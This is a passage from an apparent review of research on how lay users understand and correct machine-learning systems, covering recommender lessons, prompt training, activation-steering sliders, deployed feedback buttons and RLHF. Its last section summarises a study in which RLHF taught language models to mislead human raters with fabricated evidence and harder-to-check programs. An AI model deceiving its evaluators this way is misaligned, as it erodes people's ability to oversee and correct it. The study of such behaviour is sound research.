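In *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues did this with AuPair, an internet radio program they had built. A listener starts a station by naming an artist, and AuPair plays songs by similar artists. She can then rate a song, say that it is too mellow, tell the station to prefer "garage rock", or ban everything from the 1980s.

The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one reported any familiarity with computer science. All had a 15-minute lesson on the controls. For 30 of them, chosen at random, a researcher spent another 15 minutes explaining how AuPair worked, including what it measured in the audio files, where it found descriptions of artists and how it determined which artists were similar.

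Part of that lesson covered tf-idf, a common measure of how much a word reveals about a text. In its standard form, the weight of a word *w* for an artist *a* is

$$\text{weight}(w, a) = n_{wa} \times \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here *n* is how often the word appears in descriptions of that artist, *N* is the number of artists, and *N<sub>w</sub>* is the number of artists whose descriptions contain the word. AuPair had about 5,300 artists. Suppose "oldies" appears in descriptions of 1,325 of them and "Merseybeat", the style of the early Beatles, in descriptions of 53. With natural logarithms, each occurrence of "oldies" counts 1.4 and each occurrence of "Merseybeat" counts 4.6. A listener who knows this has a reason to type "Merseybeat", while one who doesn't might type "oldies" and not understand why the station has barely changed.

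Participants then used AuPair at home for five days. The researchers scored participants' mental models with six questions, asked after the lesson and again on the last day. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and four possible actions. Participants chose one action and said how many of the options they could rule out.

$$\text{Score} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} c_i k_i$$

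Each answer scores *c* × *k*, where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and *k* ranges from 1 to 4 depending on how many options the person could rule out. Someone with four right answers at *k* = 3 and two wrong ones at *k* = 4 scores 12 − 8 = 4. A confident wrong answer therefore loses more points than a wrong guess.

People who had the extra lesson scored significantly higher on both days. Neither group's average score changed significantly between the two days, so using AuPair for five days didn't teach the group without the lesson much about how it worked. It did raise their confidence in their own account of AuPair from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, as high as that of the people who had the lesson.

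The extra lesson did not make people significantly more satisfied with their stations or more likely to say that adjusting them was worth the effort. The study used satisfaction as a proxy for accuracy, because only the listener can judge whether a station suits her. Some participants wanted music that AuPair didn't have, which could have hidden a benefit from the lesson. The randomised comparison therefore shows that the lesson improved people's understanding, but not that it helped them make better corrections.

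The paper's more hopeful claims rest on correlations. People whose scores rose most between the two tests were more likely to find their adjustments worthwhile, and they spent less time using AuPair. They also tended to be more satisfied, although that result just missed statistical significance. But the change in score accounted for only about 7% of the variation in how worthwhile people found the effort. Someone who liked her station may have paid more attention to it and so learned more.

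Kulesza and colleagues thought it unlikely that making adjustments had improved people's mental models, rather than the other way round, because the number of adjustments was correlated with improvement only among people who'd had the extra lesson (0.39, compared with 0.01 for the others). But with about 30 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 13% of the time, by a standard test. The count of adjustments also included asking for the next song and looking up a song's features, which don't correct anything.

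The technical material didn't seem to overwhelm people. The two groups reported similar mental effort, and 22 of the 30 people who had the extra lesson ended the study more confident about using unfamiliar software, compared with 16 of the 32 who didn't have it.

### Learning to state requirements

AuPair's listeners could choose from a set of controls, but someone writing a prompt starts with an empty text box, and untrained users often don't know what to put in it. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) taught people to write requirements, which are statements of what a program should do, such as "Start the response with a tl;dr" (a very short summary). They argue that software can increasingly handle tricks of wording, such as giving the model a role to play, so people should practise saying what they want.

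The trial had 30 participants with little or no background in language processing. Their fields ranged from literature to mechanical engineering and information systems, so some may have known how to program and may not have been lay users.

Before and after the training, each person wrote prompts to reproduce one game and one chatbot. They could play the game, a version of tic-tac-toe or Connect 4 with unusual features, and read sample conversations with the chatbot. Each program had an expert list of requirements. The overall score averaged the percentage of those requirements that the prompt stated correctly and the percentage of expected features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. For the chatbots, the researchers graded ten conversations per prompt, so the score reflects more than a single changed answer.

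Half the participants spent 40 minutes practising writing requirements for a version of Tetris and an email proofreader. A tutor chatbot compared their requirements with the expert list and hinted at the most serious fault. For example, it told someone who had swapped the rows and columns to check the size of the board. When participants got a requirement right, they saw the expert's wording. When they got a requirement wrong in Tetris, the software could show them a game that followed it. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" might produce a game in which pieces can move upwards. The researchers checked a sample of this feedback and found that 89% of it was appropriate.

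The control group watched a 20-minute YouTube tutorial on prompting and then practised on the same two programs with ChatGPT.

| | Requirements training | Ordinary tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score before | 21.9% | 24.8% |
| Overall score after | 40.9% | about 25.5% |
| Average prompt length afterwards | 796 characters | 458 characters |
| Changed a requirement after seeing ChatGPT's output | 8 of 15 people | 2 of 15 people |

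The trained group's requirements improved by 25 percentage points and the resulting programs by 13. People improved mainly by leaving out fewer requirements. The average number missing fell from 5.6 to 3.2, while the number of incorrect ones rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Even after training, the best score was only 63%.

The last row of the table reports the closest the trial came to testing correction. After the final chatbot task, participants ran their prompts in ChatGPT and could revise them. Of the eight trained people who changed their requirements, five succeeded fully, two succeeded partly, and one added a mistake. In the control group, five people changed nothing and eight changed only things like wording or grammar.

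Better requirements generally went with better programs, with a correlation of 0.71. Connect 4 was an exception, at 0.10. GPT-4o sometimes wrote a plain text version of that game and sometimes a graphical one, depending partly on whether the person asked for visual effects. The text version always displayed whose turn it was, even when nobody had asked for it. Six people who got the graphical version had correctly asked for this message, but only one of their games displayed it, so a better prompt could produce a worse game. When the researchers gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a newer model, the correlation for Connect 4 rose to 0.67.

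The trial can't separate the benefit of concentrating on requirements from the benefit of having a tutor, because the control group practised without one. The trained group had also seen parts of the experts' lists for the practice programs, which gave them an idea of how much detail the graders expected. The final test came straight after the training, so it isn't clear how long the improvement lasts.

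### Learning by building a model

People might also learn about machine learning by training a model themselves. In *Technical Understanding from IML Hands-on Experience*, Kawabe, Nakao and colleagues (2023) tried this with visitors to a Japanese science museum. Staff demonstrated a program that learns to tell sounds apart, but didn't teach the principles behind it. Groups of visitors then recorded sounds from online videos, sorted them into their own categories and tested the resulting model. One family wanted to detect trains at a level crossing, and realised that their model would also need recordings of silence.

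One person from each group took a short quiz. The analysis covered 61 of them, aged 7 to 49, and 41 of these had never studied or built AI. People answered correctly about 84% of the time on a question about what the model needs to learn, and 73% of the time on how to improve it. Those with no AI experience did slightly better than the others on every question. Kawabe and colleagues suggest that prior knowledge misled some people, for example by making them look for meaning in the axes of the program's map of sounds, when the axes had no meaning.

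The quiz results are weak evidence that the visitors learned anything, because they took no quiz beforehand and there was no comparison group. The questions were also easy. "Record sounds" counted as a right answer to the first, and visitors had just watched a member of staff do that. Kawabe and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer correctly may not be able to apply the idea to a model of their own.

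Spending more time with the program didn't reliably help either. When the researchers grouped people by how they had used it, the two groups most active on the map were the worst at explaining how it placed sounds, with 42% and 56% right, compared with at least 73% in the other groups. Similarly, five days of using AuPair barely changed people's understanding. Saint-Germier, Matuszewski and Bevilacqua are more optimistic in *Machine Learning, Understanding, and Interaction*, where they argue from a case study of CoMo, a system that lets users link gestures to sounds, that interacting with a model can produce a form of understanding. Such understanding may be easier to gain when users feel every mistake in their own movements.

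*TofuML* (Kawabe, Fukuda and colleagues, 2025), a later museum project that focused on enjoyment, put a similar sound classifier into a small wheeled toy that moves, shakes or lights up in response to sounds. In a laboratory comparison, 19 people, 12 of them with no experience of AI, found the toy more fun than a screen version and thought it taught them more about AI. The researchers didn't measure how well anyone's model worked, because participants had invented their own tasks and there was no common test.

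### Which lessons carry over

The AuPair lesson took only 15 minutes, and people still remembered it five days later, but much of it applied only to one program. Ma and colleagues argue that learning how a particular language model behaves can be wasted effort, because models change quickly while the user's goals mostly stay the same. Their lesson took 40 minutes and carried over from Tetris and proofreading to different games and chatbots. With o3-mini, the trained group's prompts improved even more, by 23 percentage points against 2 for the control group. But participants hadn't written new prompts for o3-mini, so this shows that their prompts worked with another model but doesn't show that they could learn from its mistakes. People who had practised with Explanation Navigator also did better on new applicants, but only with the kind of explanation they already knew.

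None of these experiments focused on teaching people to test a model, although several results suggest that people need this training. Many of Ma and colleagues' participants left out the message for a tied game because they hadn't played the sample game to a tie. The volunteers who took the Weka tutorial could explain why people should test a model on new data, but still chose whichever model had the highest accuracy. A habit of trying unusual cases might carry over to other systems better than knowledge of tf-idf, because a tied game is worth checking whichever model wrote the program.

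### Who should do the work

Training can shift work from the designer to the user. AuPair's designers could have shown how many artists each word describes, much as EluciDebug shows how many messages contain a word before the user adds it. A listener could then have seen that "Merseybeat" was more specific than "oldies" without a lesson on tf-idf. A designer would add such a display once, whereas a 15-minute lesson for each of 20 programs would take every user five hours, and users might need a refresher after each update. The lessons would also be harder for some users. Ma and colleagues report that 40 minutes was difficult for participants who weren't native English speakers. And if a company has offered training, it can more easily blame users when their corrections fail.

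Ma and colleagues reply that no interface can supply a requirement the user hasn't expressed. They tested this with Prompt Maker, a popular tool that rewrites prompts. It improved the control group's final prompts, but even then the group gained only 7.3 points, compared with 19.1 for the trained group without the tool. Prompt Maker could add common requirements, such as a message for a tied game, but it never added an unusual one, crossing out the winning cells, to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. It also introduced mistakes, such as changing letters to numbers for four of the five people who had asked for lists marked A, B and C.

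Ma and colleagues expect a model's questions to become tedious if it asks about everything unclear. They also point out that a model may not detect that anything is missing. If a player wants X's and O's in Connect 4 but doesn't mention them, the model will probably draw the usual discs without asking.

This reply is convincing for information that only the user has, but it doesn't justify making her learn how the recommender calculates similarity. The designer already knows that and can build it into the controls.

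The trial also doesn't quite test the reply, because participants didn't have the missing requirements in mind. They had overlooked them in the sample games and conversations. Prompt Maker was given only the prompts, so software that could also examine the samples might have found many more of the requirements. The tutor could point out what was missing only because it had an expert's list. Someone designing her own chatbot has no such list, and the trial didn't test whether the training would help her write one.

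## Experiments with controls on a language model's internal state

Ma and colleagues found that people who write prompts often leave out requirements because they don't think of them. An interface could instead present possible requirements as labelled controls, so that the user only has to recognise what she wants. Several recent chatbot interfaces base such controls on readings of the language model's internal state, and the user changes the model's behaviour by moving a slider or clicking a button. People are bad at working out which sentence in a model's written reasoning mattered. With these controls the user doesn't have to do that, but she does have to trust the labels.

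### From a probe to a slider

When a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, its activations, which every layer of the network updates. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from 2023, the list has 5,120 numbers. A probe is a simple formula that reads one attribute from them, such as whether the user is well off:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta \cdot h}}$$

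Here *h* is the list of activations and *θ* is a list of weights, one for each activation. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability *p*. Researchers fit the weights on texts for which they already know the answer.

To change the model's behaviour, software adds a steering vector *v* to the activations while the model is writing:

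$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector can be the probe's weights or the difference between the model's average activations for two opposite kinds of text, such as formal and informal. The slider sets *α*, which determines how far to push and in which direction.

Suppose an invented model has only two activations, *h* is (2, 1), and the probe for "well off" has the weights (0.6, 0.8). The weighted sum is 2, so the probe gives 88%. If the user sets *α* to −4 and the software uses the probe's weights as *v*, the activations become (−0.4, −2.2), the weighted sum becomes −2, and the reading drops to 12%.

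Moving the slider does not change the model's trained weights. When the slider returns to zero, the model behaves exactly as before, and people who use the model without the slider notice no difference.

The reading in this example was bound to fall because the software pushed the activations along the direction that the probe measures. That fall doesn't show whether the model's answers change. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 30 questions for each of four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. One question was how to style one's hair for a formal event. LLaMa2Chat answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 had to match each answer to its setting.

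When the probes that read the attributes best were used for steering, GPT-4 was right on 80% to 93% of the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's message, just before the model replies. These were slightly worse at reading the attributes but better for steering, with GPT-4 right on 93% to 100% of the questions. The number on a display and the control beside it may therefore need different vectors, even if they have the same name.

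### What a chatbot assumes about its user

Chen and colleagues built these probes into TalkTuner, a chatbot with a dashboard that shows its current estimates of the four user attributes. The user can pin an attribute, for example by setting "male" to 100% or 0%, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried the dashboard. Most had a background in science or technology and 16 were students or researchers, so the sample probably included few lay users. They asked for advice on an outfit for a birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chatbot for one task, could see the dashboard for another, and could both see and change it for the third.

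Users could easily notice mistakes here because they knew their own age and gender. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about 78% of the time for age, gender and education. Over whole conversations, it was right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%). A wrong value could still help explain the chatbot's answers. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman.

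Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One had asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned eight days. Three people got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Another participant, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings for a better answer "didn't actually match my profile".

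She could improve her own answers only by misdescribing herself, and the chatbot would keep giving less detail to other women. This is good evidence that lay users might be able to use such a dashboard to find faults, but finding them doesn't correct the model. Some of the faults may also be exaggerated, because pinning an attribute applies the same strong push in every conversation. A model that had only guessed that a user was poor might respond less crudely. In the researchers' test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but with the user's status set to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

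The study mainly measured the dashboard's accuracy and people's opinions. Participants were significantly more willing to use the dashboard than the ordinary chatbot, and five said without prompting that they preferred the controls to typing out their details. Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred about them. Nobody independently graded whether the controls led to better advice.

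### Sliders for personal preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring that. Its 14 participants varied in how often they used language models, but the paper doesn't report what they knew about machine learning. Each participant rated four preferences, such as budget versus luxury, from 1 to 10, then planned gifts, a holiday, a restaurant visit and a week's meals with four different chatbots.

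Users could steer the first chatbot only through prompts. The second had a slider from −100 to 100 for the relevant preference. The third asked people beforehand to choose one answer from each of several pairs of samples, and calculated a setting from their choices. The fourth adjusted its setting during the conversation, so a complaint about expensive gifts moved the setting towards cheaper ones.

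The researchers measured how strongly an answer expressed a preference by comparing it with Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops. For cost, the score was the answer's similarity to reviews of expensive places minus its similarity to reviews of cheap ones. They then calculated how closely these scores correlated with people's stated preferences and with the strength of the steering, where 1 would be a perfect match.

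| Chatbot | Match with stated preference | Match with steering strength |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 0.11 | – |
| Slider | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Choice between sample answers | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Adjusted from conversation | 0.26 | 0.40 |

The slider worked as intended, with answers that followed the setting fairly well and matched what people had said they wanted. The results for the chatbot with sample answers are harder to explain, because its answers matched people's preferences best but had almost no relation to how strongly the software was steering. For one participant, the procedure had mistakenly settled on cheap gifts, and the participant kept asking for "reputable or designer options" until the chatbot complied. Ordinary prompting therefore probably explains some of the chatbot's 0.59 match with preferences.

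The significance tests for these correlations must also have treated each reply, rather than each person, as a data point, because a correlation of 0.46 wouldn't be significant with 14 people. The prompt-only chatbot was a weak comparison, as Bo and colleagues acknowledge, because it didn't help people describe what they wanted.

On average, people didn't rate any of the steered chatbots significantly higher than the prompt-only one for satisfaction, control or likelihood of using it again. Every participant's favourite was a steered chatbot, but six preferred the slider, five the one that adjusted itself and three the one with sample answers, and people often disliked the others. One participant couldn't tell what the slider's numbers meant, because the way the chatbot represented a quality might differ from the user's idea of it.

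### Controls that software finds and names

Bo and colleagues chose their preferences in advance, whereas the writing tool in *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) searches for useful controls automatically. It generates 30 versions of a text and finds up to three directions in which the model's activations vary most between versions. Another language model then compares examples from the two ends of each direction and names it. For an urgent message to colleagues, the resulting sliders were "Urgency", "Formality" and "Directness".

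Sixteen people, all experienced with prompting, revised five drafts with the sliders and five by prompting the same model. They took 3.2 minutes per draft with the sliders and 5.7 with prompts, and found the sliders much less demanding. They rated their success equally high with both methods, but the paper reports no independent rating of the texts.

All but one of the participants disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. This is surprising for changes such as formality. Before the sliders appeared, one participant had asked for "more seriousness", then recognised "Formality" as what they had meant, and another had wanted a message to be "more straight to the point" and picked "Directness". For at least these two, the slider seems to have supplied a better word for an idea they already had. The claim is more convincing for the participant who wanted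 a storm to feel uncomfortable, didn't know how to describe this, and liked a slider called "Dissonance".

Researchers can also search for controls across a whole model with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, small network that rewrites the activations *x* as a much longer list *z*, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild the originals from it. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

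$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$. The second penalizes using many entries of *z* at once. Each entry is a feature with its own vector, which software can add to the activations like any other steering vector. Because the network has to represent each text with only a few features, researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognizable idea, such as baseball.

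But the features come without names, and there are tens of thousands of them. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes the usual solution. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of the feature. A second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be in other passages, and more accurate predictions give the description a higher score. A user who moves a slider called "baseball" may therefore be relying on a name that no person has checked. The scoring also doesn't test how moving the slider changes the model's output.

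### When the label misleads

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, found only a weak link between how interpretable an autoencoder's features are and how well they steer a model. Across 90 autoencoders trained on three language models, the rank correlation was 0.30. Of two autoencoders picked at random, the one with more interpretable features would also steer better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. When the researchers kept only the features that most affected the model's choice of next word, steering improved a great deal but the link disappeared.

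A feature's name describes the texts in which the feature is active, which may not match what the feature makes the model do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature of a small Qwen model called "AI self-disclaimer", named for phrases in which a chatbot points out that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model included a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. A user who wanted more disclaimers would presumably turn the feature up. At a setting of 500, the model instead began to sound like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. In a Gemma model, turning down a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with fluent answers in which the model spoke as "we".

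Sliders can also interfere with each other. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned down three features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Turning down any one of them did not affect a recipe for tomato soup or instructions for changing a tyre. With all three turned down, the model wrote sentences with placeholders instead of ingredients and tools. The usual automatic checks for broken text can miss such damage. In some settings, they found no faults even though the model's vocabulary had shrunk to a third of its normal variety.

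Steering one attribute can change the readings of others, because the probes read the same activations. In the invented model above, suppose another probe estimates whether the user is an adult and has the weights (1, 0). Before steering, it gives 88%. After the user turns down "well off", the first activation is −0.4 and the "adult" reading falls to 40%, although the user did not change that control. Only a reading whose direction is at right angles to the steering vector stays the same. A chatbot passes the changed activations through many more layers, so the effects are harder to predict than in a concept bottleneck model.

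In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured the side effects of steering 300 features in each of four language models. Steering a feature in the same way could have different effects in different texts and could disturb unrelated features. Software could partly predict which features could be steered with fewer side effects, but the best predictors differed from model to model. The safe range of a slider can also be narrow. With some autoencoders tested in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a slightly wrong strength made the model repeat the same words over and over.

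People can notice some of these side effects. DimSteer's participants rated the accuracy of its labels at a median of 5 out of 7. When asked whether the sliders changed only what their labels described, their median rating was 4.5, not significantly above the midpoint. Thirteen of the 16 used a display that marked the changed words, which let them check a paragraph quickly. A dashboard user who asks for travel advice can't as easily see that the model has left out a direct flight.

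### Sliders or a plain request

Most people would simply tell a chatbot to write more formally or keep to a budget. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering, this works better than autoencoder features. AxBench gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for fluency (*F*), for following the instruction (*I*) and for including the intended idea (*C*), and combines them:

$$\text{Score} = \frac{3}{1/F + 1/I + 1/C}$$

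A zero on any of the three scores makes the overall score zero. In *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), for example, a model steered with a "China" feature answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The response got full marks for expressing the idea but zero overall. With an "alcohol" feature, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning to drink responsibly, and that response scored 1.5 overall.

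Jørgensen and Hansen replaced feature names written by language models with tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Features chosen and named this way steered the model much better, almost as well as a method that trains a small set of extra weights, so better labels help. But they worked less well than prompting. The researchers describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research.

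The paper also mentions a small user study in which Danish bachelor's students on a course about signals and data rated outputs but didn't steer a model. The researchers wanted to compare the students' scores with those of the AI judge. The students tended to be more generous on some scores, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the judge was biased towards one method. The paper doesn't say how many students took part, and given their course, they probably weren't lay users.

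A display of a model's internal state can also support ordinary prompting. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), people recruited through Prolific wrote instructions for an emotional-support chatbot. Before talking to it, some saw a chart of traits predicted from the model's activations, such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). Participants could change the chatbot only by rewriting their instructions.

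Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse, so they had plenty to learn from the chart. Yet those who saw it revised their instructions in much the same way as those who didn't, and trusted their chatbots more. The researchers also measured misjudgment against the model's own activations, which don't always predict what a chatbot will say, as the disclaimer feature shows.

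Prompts have practical advantages too. Steering needs access to a model's activations, so the researchers all used fairly small open models, and only the companies that run closed models could add such sliders to them. Users can also prompt for things that nobody has made a slider for. A slider is more convenient when users want a little more or less of something, or want a preference to last without repeating it. But users who forget that a slider is on may keep writing prompts that conflict with it, like the participant who kept asking for designer gifts.

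## User feedback in deployed systems

Participants in the experiments had set aside time to work on a model, and most could soon see what their changes did. People who use a model at work or at home have other things to do, and they may never find out whether their feedback had any effect.

### No time to correct the model

For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a model that used 461 facts about a child and family, such as their ages and any earlier reports, to estimate how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. The model gave staff this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. They were experts in child welfare with no background in machine learning, and usually spent five to ten minutes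 on a case.

In a first session, three teams reviewed old cases with only the score. They tended to ignore it when they disagreed with it, although one team went back over a family's history because the score was so high. Zytek and colleagues then built several displays to explain the score and tested them with 13 screeners, who completed 73 case reviews. The screeners found a list of the facts that had raised or lowered the score helpful in 92% of reviews, but found a page where they could change a fact and see the new score helpful in only 16%. Nobody chose the ranking of facts by their importance to the model overall. Subject experts in other settings have leaned towards such global explanations, but these screeners were deciding about one child.

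The researchers saw no sign that the screeners used the explanations to correct errors in the model's logic. They suggest that the screeners had no time to review the model's quality, analysed every case themselves, and used the score only as an extra warning. The screeners were also uneasy about the model, so they disregarded it when it seemed wrong. They almost never asked how it worked, and their one request was mostly for a broad overview.

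These reasons are plausible, but the study didn't test them. None of the displays let screeners change the model, so a screener who found a fault could only have reported it. The facts in the displays were simulated, and at least one screener noticed that they didn't match the written report, which was another reason to distrust the score. The researchers recorded what screeners said about the displays and how much they relied on the score, but not whether they made better decisions.

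Some screeners noticed things that looked wrong. One saw that missing dates of birth for two parents had lowered a child's score considerably and couldn't see why that would protect the child. The correlation may be spurious, or it may be a useful clue that looks wrong, like "problems" in the car-product reviews, if families with gaps in their records are often ones the county has had little reason to deal with. The screeners couldn't tell which from a coloured bar during a ten-minute discussion.

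### Teaching a thermostat

A learning thermostat treats every adjustment as feedback, even when the user doesn't mean to teach it anything. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman (2013) interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had the first version of the Nest, which builds a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people make. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks. Most participants were technically skilled, and many were software developers, so few were lay users.

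One man turned the temperature down while his pregnant daughter was visiting, and his Nest thermostat began to do the same every day. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. He had in effect labelled the right temperature for one evening, but had no way to specify that the label applied only during her visit. EluciDebug's rule was to always act on user feedback, but here the Nest followed the man's feedback too closely.

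Others tried to correct the Nest based on guesses about how it worked. One deleted all the temporary changes it had stored. It then stopped learning, and he assumed this was his fault. Another wondered why the Nest no longer switched to its energy-saving setting when the house was empty. He thought he might have taught it not to by telling it too often that he was home, but months later he concluded that it was badly placed to detect movement. A third man turned the same feature off after it let his home heat up to about 80°F while he was working there. He still walked past the thermostat every hour for the rest of the day so that it would detect him.

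All three had noticed a fault and had an idea about its cause, but the Nest didn't explain its behaviour, so they couldn't check whether they were right.

Nine participants said that the Nest remembered their settings well enough, and many of them kept regular hours. Eight said the learning didn't work well. The most dependable correction was to edit the schedule by hand, but the Nest was supposed to set the schedule automatically. One man found an easier method. He erased a schedule that was "all over the map" and then changed the temperature no more than three times a day, so that the Nest would have less noisy data to learn from.

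Yang and Newman proposed letting people mark an adjustment as an exception, so that the software wouldn't learn from it. They didn't build or test this, and they doubted that people would always know at the time that they were making an exception. Their study is old, and it recorded people's experiences without measuring how well the schedules suited them.

### Buttons with small effects

YouTube gives users several ways to reject a recommendation. *Meager and inadequate* describes a Mozilla Foundation experiment that tested whether they work. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned each person to one of six groups. For five of the groups, the extension put a "Stop Recommending" button on every video. In four of these, the button sent YouTube a different kind of feedback, and in the fifth, a control group, it sent nothing. The sixth group had no button.

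The researchers analysed data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022. Mozilla doesn't report what these people knew about machine learning, and people who install such an extension are probably more dissatisfied with YouTube than most. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos, each consisting of one that a volunteer had rejected and one that YouTube recommended to that person later. If the two were too similar, they counted the second as a bad recommendation. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* gives the reduction for each kind of feedback, compared with the control group:

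| What the button sent | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

This is rare evidence from a system in everyday use that feedback improved what a model did next, though two of the four buttons helped only slightly. People would have struggled to notice even the larger effects. Mozilla estimated that when the button did nothing, about 2.3% of later recommendations, or 23 in every 1,000, resembled a given rejected video. A 43% reduction would leave about 13, and a 12% reduction about 20. These figures are rough because the percentage reductions come from a different selection of videos, but someone scrolling through recommendations would be unlikely to notice the difference between 23 and 20. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people about how much control they felt they had.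 According to its report, as quoted by India TV (2022), some felt that the buttons changed nothing, and many relied on trial and error.

The result depends on what a button is supposed to do. According to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*, YouTube replied that its controls apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* acknowledges that one click needn't suppress a topic for good, and that people's later viewing may justify similar recommendations. Someone who rejects one list of frightening film scenes may be tired of that list rather than of horror films. Still, the button that tells YouTube not to recommend a channel didn't always stop recommendations from that channel. Rejected channels made up about 0.1% of later recommendations in the group with this button, compared with 0.4% in the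 control group. Some people may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla thinks this is unlikely to explain every case.

Mozilla wanted YouTube to label each feedback button with its effect, such as blocking future recommendations on a topic, instead of the opinion it expresses. Users would then at least know what to expect and could tell when a button had failed.

Making feedback easier seems to produce more of it. People with the extension's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, and people without it gave 37. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people gave very large amounts. Mozilla found a significant difference, 50 pieces per 1,000 videos against 23, after it left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But that excludes people for the behaviour the button was meant to change, so it is weaker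 evidence than the original comparison. More feedback would also do little for users if each click has as small an effect as "Dislike".

### How ratings train a chatbot

A rejected video mainly affects one person's recommendations, whereas ratings of a chatbot's answers can change the model for everyone. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. In its standard form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

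$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the language model to write higher-scoring answers.

When a person chooses one answer over another without giving a reason, the reward model has to estimate what people like from many such choices. If people often prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the model will give confident answers higher scores.

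Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. They used two small language models, one that chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and another that wrote programs to solve set problems. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on the preferences of visitors to a public chatbot-comparison site. There weren't enough ratings of programs, so the researchers instead rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. They chose this substitute because people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

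Human raters then judged answers from before and after the training. The 35 who judged the arguments were experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, so many of them were probably lay users. They could consult the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They could run each program and had ten minutes to judge it.

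| Share of judgements | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from judged arguments: raters wrong | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, reward from chatbot preferences: raters wrong | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs: raters wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Questions, judged arguments: wrong answers accepted | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot preferences: wrong answers accepted | 46.7% | 70.2% |
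| Programs: wrong answers accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely got better at the tasks, but raters approved of their answers more often. With the first reward model, raters of the arguments ended up doing worse than chance. These raters used the full three minutes both times, and the students wrote slightly more tests for the later programs, so neither group had become careless.

After training, the models made up more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less. Their programs were harder to read, and some incorrect programs passed every test a rater wrote. A probe of the model's activations did little better than chance at detecting flawed programs, although a similar probe had almost perfectly detected them in a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them. Wen and colleagues suggest helping raters with software that criticises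 answers, writes test cases or argues the other side, though few researchers had tested such aids on misleading mistakes.

### A dispute about the training

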